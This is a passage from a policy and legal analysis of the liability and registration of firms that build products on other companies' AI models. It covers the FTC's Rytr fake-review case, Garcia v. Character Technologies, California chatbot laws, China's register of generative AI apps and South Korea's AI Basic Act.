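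The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) cover a different contract, between a public body and the firm that sells it an AI system. If C sold its tool to a city council on these terms, it would have to describe the third-party tools inside it and their licences. It would also have to keep logs for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end. The council could audit C once a year, and again after any substantial modification.

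Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, a law firm's summary of the clauses, suggests that private companies can use them too. But the clauses create no duties for A or E. The clause on data assumes that the seller or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets, but C has no access to A's. An optional clause would require C to hand over the system's source code and training data to explain a decision. C should strike out these promises unless A has agreed to support them.

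The clauses also leave the buyer to answer the hardest technical question, which is how accurate the system must be. They require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and provide a blank annex in which to define it. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* (Sanchez-Graells) uses this clause as its main example of how little the revised version improved on the earlier one. A council that knows little about AI would have to fill in the annex itself or accept C's figures, which would depend partly on what A and B were willing to disclose.

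## The Rytr case and the liability of wrapper vendors in the United States

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so wrapper vendors are subject mostly to older rules on deception and defective products, along with a few new state laws. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the deception rules to Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews. The FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the means to deceive, and Rytr settled. In December 2025, under a new chairman, the FTC cancelled the settlement because it no longer thought Rytr had broken the law.

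### What Rytr sold

Rytr's customers could choose from 43 kinds of text, such as emails and story plots. For "Testimonial & Review", they picked a tone and typed a few keywords. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, unlimited use cost $29 a month, and the company earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023.

The model was almost certainly OpenAI's GPT-3, although the FTC never named it and brought no charge against OpenAI. In Starter Story's *I Built A Simple AI Writing Tool That Makes $60K/Year*, Rytr's founder, Abhi Godara, recalled getting the idea while working with GPT-3 on a chatbot. In Napier's *Interview with Abhi Godara*, he described Rytr's contribution as preparing the customer's request and formatting the answer. He didn't say outright whose API Rytr used, but when the service launched in April 2021, a small firm could get GPT-3 only from OpenAI.

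The FTC objected that the feature invented facts. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it wrote a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog now had a shinier coat and shed less. Godara told Napier that Rytr tried to steer the model away from exact figures, but a request about a replica Gucci bag produced a review that gave the bag's capacity as 8 litres.

Rytr's records also showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 in December 2022, or about 1,260 a day, for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Rytr could return up to three drafts per request, so this subscriber may have wanted only a third as many reviews, which is still more than 400 a day.

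### The means and instrumentalities theory

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Rytr hadn't lied to shoppers itself, so the FTC relied on the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a firm that gives others the means to deceive the public also breaks Section 5.

The theory comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, which falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held the company responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. A wrapper vendor can be in a similar position, since it may never deal with the people its customers deceive.

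The FTC also charged Rytr with an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC argued that shoppers couldn't recognise the fake reviews, that honest businesses would lose sales, and that the feature had almost no legitimate use. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that facilitate them, face too few consequences.

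Rytr had already removed the feature when the FTC published the complaint in September 2024. The settlement, which the FTC made final that December, banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

### The dissents and the reversal

Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that almost anything that helps people write, from pencils to Microsoft Word, can help somebody write a lie. In his view, a seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks Section 5 only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to deceive. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, called the harm speculative and said the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits.

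Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on December 22, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identified three kinds of case in which the means and instrumentalities theory can apply, and found that Rytr fitted none of them.

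| Kind of case | Earlier example | Why the FTC decided it didn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales material | A supplier gave shops deceptive list prices, which they repeated to customers | Rytr hadn't created deceptive marketing material itself |
| An inherently deceptive product | Companies made punch boards for illegal lotteries in shops | People could use the tool to draft honest reviews |
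| A product with lawful uses, supplied to someone the seller knows or should know will misuse it | A clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that it knew was misleading buyers | The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any unlawful use |

The FTC cited no new facts, and its legal reasons came largely from the two dissents. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody argued for keeping the order. No court ruled on either decision, and a future Commission could return to the 2024 position.

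Ferguson's comparison with pencils and Word is weak, because neither makes up a customer's experience. Holyoak defended the made-up details more specifically, arguing that a false remark about shedding might remind a real dog owner that the shedding had got worse, and so lead to a better review. That is plausible for someone writing one review, but it can't explain 39,200 reviews.

The argument about knowledge is stronger, but Ferguson stated the test in two ways. In most of the dissent he would accept "reason to know", but in its conclusion he requires proof that the seller "knew". The difference matters for wrapper vendors because they usually keep records of what their customers do. A test of actual knowledge would reward a vendor for not looking at those records, so "reason to know" is the better rule.

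Under that rule, the FTC might have had a good case, but it did not plead it. Someone who generates 400 reviews a day of replica handbags and watches is plainly not reviewing their own purchases, and Rytr had the figures. The 2024 majority cited them to show likely harm but never alleged that Rytr should have drawn that conclusion from them. The reversal was therefore defensible on the complaint as written, though it doesn't show that Rytr acted responsibly.

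### How much evidence of harm to require

The FTC didn't identify any published review that Rytr had generated. This was a serious gap that it could probably have filled. It had examples of the generated text and knew that one subscriber had produced hundreds of reviews for named garage door companies in places such as Beverly Hills and Grand Rapids. Its staff could have searched review sites for the same wording. Even a few matches would have answered much of the dissents' criticism.

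However, the FTC Act also covers practices that are only "likely to cause" injury, so the agency doesn't have to wait for victims, and sometimes it shouldn't. The evidence against the Kumma teddy bear came from adult researchers, and it would have been wrong to leave the toy on sale until a child was hurt.

The evidence a regulator needs should depend on how serious the harm is and what the regulator wants the vendor to do. If a product could seriously injure someone, repeatable tests of its ordinary use should be enough to stop sales. Fake reviews mostly cost people money, so it is reasonable to ask for some evidence of real misuse before banning the feature. A lighter remedy needs less evidence. Holyoak was right that the ban on Rytr went too far, because a limit of 20 reviews a day would have stopped the heaviest users without affecting most honest ones. A person who claims compensation,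 however, has to show an actual injury.

Wrapper vendors remain liable for their own false claims. Ferguson supported the FTC's case accusing DoNotPay of deceiving customers about what its AI service could do. Businesses that publish fake reviews are also still breaking the law.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

People who are harmed usually sue under state law. In most states, a company that sells a finished product under its own name is liable for its defects even if another company's part caused them. So if a court treated Kumma as a defective product, FoloToy couldn't escape liability by blaming GPT-4o. The injured person may also be able to sue the part's supplier. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known attempt to do this with AI.

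Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to AI characters on Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its founders, two former Google engineers. She also sued Google. Character Technologies ran its own model, so it wasn't a wrapper vendor in the usual sense. The case is still relevant to wrappers because of the ruling on Google, which allegedly supplied technology for the model and the computing to run it.

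In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), issued in May, the judge let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in building the component into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

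Google had published some of its research on language models. The judge held that Google wouldn't be liable merely because Character Technologies had used similar technology. But Garcia also alleged that the app's model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised computing. Those allegations were enough for the component claim to continue.

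The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. For that claim, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Google's staff had studied the dangers of an earlier model, LaMDA, and Google had refused to release it to the public in 2021 for safety reasons. The judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that later evidence could undo that inference, for example by showing that Google believed the problems had since been fixed.

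Google told Law360 that it had not created or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026, before any jury had decided whether that was true, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas (Associated Press, 2026). The two founders were also part of the agreement, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The court filings didn't disclose the terms or show how much of the cost Google accepted.

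### What the ruling means for companies that sell model access

A trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts, but future plaintiffs can copy its argument. If a family in Florida sued OpenAI over a toy like Kumma, they could argue that GPT-4o was a defective component because its safeguards weakened in long conversations. OpenAI could reply that the model was suitable for its intended adult users, and that the toymaker had put it in the wrong product.

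It would be harder to show that OpenAI had substantially participated in making the toy. The judge in *Garcia* contrasted Google's services, which were allegedly tailored to Character Technologies, with the general services that Twitter offered everyone. The Supreme Court had refused to treat Twitter's services as assistance to the terrorists who used them. A standard API is closer to Twitter's service, so a model company that helped design a particular toy would be more exposed to liability. That risk could discourage suppliers from helping their customers with safety, but the Restatement, a legal summary that Florida's courts follow, doesn't count technical advice alone as substantial participation.

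If the model company and the app maker are both liable, state law determines how they divide the damages. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, while in California an injured person can often recover all their financial losses from either one. An indemnity clause like OpenAI's may then require the app maker to pay the model company's share.

There seems to be no American judgment from 2026 that holds a firm liable for harm from a product it built on another company's model. The nearest ruling is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a California federal judge decided in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a claim that Workday, which sells AI screening tools, had acted as the employers' agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists it among cases on responsibility for automated decisions. A vendor of a hiring tool could face the same claim whether it trained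 the model or rented it, because the theory depends on what work the employer delegates to it.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its models and agents, claiming that the company had tested them without adequate safeguards. A ruling could clarify what model companies owe the public, but would do little to settle what app makers owe.

### State laws that reach wrapper vendors

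California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated media, affects most wrapper vendors only through the model company's licence. SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to them directly if they offer companion chatbots. These are AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The duties fall on the "operator", who makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. A company that offers such a chatbot there is an operator even if it rents its model from OpenAI, and OpenAI doesn't become one merely by supplying the model.

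An operator must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging sexual conduct. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

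FoloToy would probably be an operator if it sold Kumma in California, because the bear was designed as a friend. The law exempts customer-service bots and some simple voice assistants. General chat apps are harder to classify because the definition depends partly on what the chatbot can do. Duck.ai doesn't sell companionship, but a lonely user could treat it as a friend. Whether the law applies may depend on how much the app remembers between conversations.

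AB 316, another California law that took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had claimed that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Under AB 316, a wrapper vendor can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the model company was partly to blame. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, so the injured person needs another legal basis for the claim.

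The best-known state laws on frontier AI mostly don't apply to wrappers such as talking toys or review generators. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. In the EU example, B's fine-tuning used less than a two-millionth of that. Read literally, SB 53 might still cover a firm that fine-tunes a frontier model, because the count includes the original training. But the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also targets large developers of frontier models.

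### The AI LEAD Act and federal pre-emption

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. A wrapper vendor's liability would be somewhat uncertain, because the vendor designs its own product but runs somebody else's model. A court would have to decide whether adding a system prompt and a child's character to GPT-4o was a substantial modification.

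Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. It is competing with many other AI bills. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of them.

Several of the proposals would pre-empt, or override, state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself can't repeal them.

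In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading model companies. House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's involvement.

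The effect of pre-emption on wrapper vendors would depend on which laws count as laws about development. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also describes the pre-emption as limited to development. Such pre-emption would clearly threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 243 is more likely to survive, because it regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public. AB 316 covers both developers and users, so a court might have to decide whether part of it could remain in force.

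*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a later Senate draft would go further, overriding state AI laws while giving AI companies a federal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. If that duty applied only to companies that train models, a wrapper vendor could lose its state obligations without gaining federal ones. A good federal law would therefore have to define the duties of firms that build on somebody else's model.

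After the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the new Congress could agree on a federal standard.

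## China's register of apps built on other firms' models

China already has a procedure for firms that build on another firm's model, while Congress is debating what such firms owe in the United States. The procedure is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (国家网信办, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), in force since August 15, 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办 in Chinese), the country's internet regulator, enforces them.

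### Who must file and who must register

A firm that offers the public a service on its own model must complete a filing with the CAC, which includes a security assessment. A firm whose app directly calls a model that has already been filed only has to register with the CAC's local office. The Measures don't mention registration, but the CAC describes it in its regular notices, most recently 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Both procedures apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a vague phrase that could cover almost any public chatbot.

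A model company's filing does not cover the makers of apps built on its model, though many of them assume it does. In *企业AI备案了吗？*, the lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) describe a company that made this mistake when it added a question-and-answer feature to its product through a filed model's API. Local inspectors told it to go through a procedure of its own. Zhu and Lü explain that the regulator wants to know which apps reach the public through a model, as well as who made the model.

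A tool that only a firm's own staff use is normally outside the Measures. A tool sold only to businesses is less certain to be. The law firm Han Kun (2023) warned that such a tool may still count as a public service if the buyer uses it to answer its customers. A large enough public test can also count as a public service.

A wrapper moves from registration to filing if its maker changes the model too much. Writing prompts or connecting a database normally doesn't require filing, but substantial retraining may, and so may running an unfiled open-source model on the firm's own servers. The EU gives firms a compute threshold to check, but according to Zhu and Lü, China's published rules give no numerical threshold for fine-tuning. Zhu and Lü suggest looking at whether the weights changed, whether the model can do substantially different things, and who controls it.

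Some firms also have to file their algorithms under older rules, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) note in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that firms supplying the technology behind some AI-generated media must also file, alongside the firms that offer the service.

### What a firm submits and displays

Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau (广州市工业和信息化局) publishes a guide to both procedures, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The applicant describes its product, its training data and how it reviews content. It also submits its user agreement, its privacy policy, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Registration alone takes less work, mainly because the firm doesn't have to submit a security assessment report.

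The applicant also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off. An official can ask both accounts the same question to see how much protection comes from the app and how much from the underlying model. PIRG's researchers, who tested the Kumma teddy bear from the outside, could not make that comparison.

Once online, the app must show which filed or registered service it uses, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. It must include the model's name and filing or registration number.

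An app maker that skips these steps faces penalties under the Measures and China's cybersecurity and data laws. The Measures let officials warn a firm, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. A more immediate penalty is exclusion from app stores. Huawei's store introduced a special check of AI filings in 2026, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), so an app without the paperwork may never reach customers there.

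### How many apps are on the register

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting the additions gives the totals for the end of 2024. The later figures come from the CAC. Zhu and Lü reported those for April, the business news outlet Yicai reported those for June (第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)) and August (第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)), and the CAC itself reported those for October.

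| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and features |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registered apps have increased about ninefold since the end of 2024, and filed services about fourfold. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps, more than three times as many as in May and June. A national enforcement campaign that began at the end of April probably contributed to this rise, but the number of AI apps was growing anyway.

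The register still has fewer apps than filed services, even though one popular model can support thousands of wrappers. This may be partly because some wrapper makers retrained an open-source model and had to file. Internal tools don't count either. But many public apps are probably missing from the register.

### Enforcement against unregistered apps

The CAC targeted missing filings and registrations in its 2026 campaign. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that officials would check whether AI models complied with registration rules, and would also look for disinformation and abuse of minors' rights. From June the public could report offenders by phone or online. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area* (2026) lists 14 kinds of complaint, starting with failure to file or register.

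By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua. That number covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many products were unregistered. TechNode (2025) reported that platforms took down about 2,700 AI agents in an earlier campaign in Shanghai, but that number also covers a range of offences, from undressing people in photos to operating without registration.

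新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes a company in Jiangsu province that ran two "API relay" websites, which passed users' questions to several firms' models. The local office gave the company a warning, told it to fix the problem and demanded that it deal strictly with the staff responsible. In Sichuan, officials ordered a company to take down a mini-program inside the messaging app WeChat that offered chat and image generation without labelling the results as AI-generated.

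The CAC faulted both companies for skipping a security assessment, although an app that qualifies for registration doesn't have to submit an assessment report. The Jiangsu websites may have used unfiled models, which would rule out registration. The assessment may also be a separate duty, since the CAC cited an older rule on services that can influence public opinion as well. A small app maker who read only the Guangzhou guide could easily misjudge whether it needs an assessment.

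Officials have also used the assessment rule against access to foreign models. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that the CAC's office in Chongqing had ordered a small studio with more than ten websites to stop offering access to ChatGPT. Regulators can punish ordinary unfair competition without the AI rules or a register. Digital Watch's *Fake DeepSeek and ChatGPT services draw penalties in China* reports that China's market regulator penalised a Shanghai company on those grounds for passing off its WeChat service as the official ChatGPT.

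### What the rule achieves

A registered app has a named model and a firm that has identified itself to the authorities, so someone who gets a dangerous answer knows whom to complain to. If a model turns out to have a serious fault, officials can look up the apps that depend on it, much as a firm with a list of its software components can check whether it installed a bad version of LiteLLM.

However, the entry records only what the firm has declared. If requests were forwarded to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a registration number on Kimi's page would not have revealed it. A label that names one model is also a poor fit for a gateway that switches between several.

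The rule effectively keeps foreign models out of public apps, though no clause bans them by name. The lighter route is open only to apps that call a filed model, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve mainland China, so app makers have no filing from either firm to rely on. Foreign models with downloadable weights are a partial exception, because a Chinese firm could in principle run one and complete the full filing itself.

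Apple had to adapt to this. Its AI features, Apple Intelligence, offer ChatGPT in other countries. For China, Apple was reportedly working with Baidu and Alibaba when it won regulatory approval in July 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026).

### Censorship, delay and local differences

The Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also hold the firm that offers a service responsible for the service's output, as a producer of online content. The maker of a recipe app in China therefore has these political duties as well as the safety ones, and its list of blocked keywords has to cover both.

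The 2026 campaign shows how broad the control can be. Its second phase dealt with fake disaster footage and videos that harm children, which most governments would want to stop. It also punished accounts that used AI to rewrite the plots of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and other classic novels, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Model companies responded by restricting what their models would produce, which also restricts every app that calls those models.

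Approval also takes time. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMTEight, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Registration should be quicker, but officials haven't published a comparable average. Apple waited far longer, and its AI features were still unavailable in mainland China in October 2026, nearly two years after they first launched elsewhere (Tate, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, 2026). Some of that delay came from finding Chinese partners rather than from paperwork. In November Apple completed a further filing to add iPads and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

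Where a firm is based also matters. Beijing had registered 147 apps by January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). That was about a third of the national total. Guangdong, the home of Tencent and Huawei, had registered only 47 by late April, according to Yicai. Differences in local industry can't easily explain such a large gap, so local offices probably differ in how they apply the rule or how hard they pursue unregistered apps. Offices may also disagree about who decides, since the CAC says that local offices handle registration, but under Guangzhou's guide both kinds of application go on to the national office for a second review.

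### South Korea's alternative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also treats wrappers as a separate kind of business, but it doesn't require a filed model or a registration number. The Act distinguishes firms that develop and supply AI from firms that use a developer's AI to offer products or services. OpenAI is in the first group, and a toymaker that builds on GPT is in the second. A company that only uses an AI tool in its own work, such as a film studio, is an ordinary user and has no duties as an AI business.

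| | Firm that develops AI | Firm that offers a product using it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people about AI | When it serves users directly | Must say in advance that the product uses generative or high-impact AI, and label generated output |
| Most powerful models, trained with at least 10^26 operations | Must assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents | Seldom affected in practice |
| High-impact uses, such as hiring, loans and health care | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight and records | The same, but can rely on the developer's measures if it makes no major change |

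The last row covers a problem that the EU's Act leaves largely to contracts. A Korean firm that sells a hiring tool built on a system it hasn't altered doesn't have to repeat work its supplier has properly done. But the developer of a general-purpose model may have done none of the work specific to hiring, in which case the firm has no such work to rely on.

The Korean Act is much less strict than the Chinese rules. A Korean app maker can build on Claude or GPT and launch without asking anyone for approval. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. The Act also gives buyers and officials less information. A toymaker selling a bear like Kumma in Seoul would have to tell buyers that it uses generative AI, but not which model, and no official would have a list of similar toys.

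### A register without content control

The useful part of China's register is its record of the firm, the app, the model and a registration number. Officials can collect these details without judging what a model says. They control content through blocked keywords, test questions and the power to refuse registration. A government could drop these controls by making registration a notification, so that a firm fills in a form and receives its number automatically.

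The EU's database of high-risk systems will come close to this, but it won't cover ordinary office assistants, and the AI Act doesn't expressly require entries to name the underlying model.

A register would have helped in the Kumma case. OpenAI could have sent its warning about long conversations to every toymaker whose entry listed GPT-4o, and parents could have looked up which models the bear used. RJ Cross of PIRG thought model companies should want a list of children's products, and a public register would give that list to all of them at once.

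Getting firms to register would be the main practical difficulty. China's register has gaps even though the state can take an app offline, and a purely voluntary one would attract mostly careful firms. App stores could ask for a registration number, as Huawei's does, and model companies could ask for one when a developer opens an account. Neither would have to read the firm's registration answers. These checks would catch honest firms that forgot to register and some dishonest ones, though a firm that buys access through a relay would avoid the model company's check.

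Firms could still file false entries. A register wouldn't have settled whether FoloToy's bear ran on GPT-5.1, but a regulator could have checked a signed entry against OpenAI's records and would have had a simple ground for a penalty if the entry was false.

The more serious objection is that a government could later use a list of everyone who runs a chatbot to censor them, even if the list was made for another purpose. Even if the law bars officials from refusing an entry, a later law could give them that power. This is a good reason not to register every writing tool and recipe app, which would also burden hobbyists for little benefit. Registration is much easier to justify for toys, companion chatbots and products used in hiring or medicine, where users are vulnerable or can't see which model affects them.

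A register that only lists names would not have kept the Kumma bear off the market, because nobody would have tested it. A government that wants tests could adopt China's paired test accounts and use them to run a short, published list of checks on children's products. These checks would also be a form of content control, since they cover what a toy says about sex and knives. Unlike in the Chinese system, a toymaker could read the whole list beforehand and challenge a refusal in an independent court.
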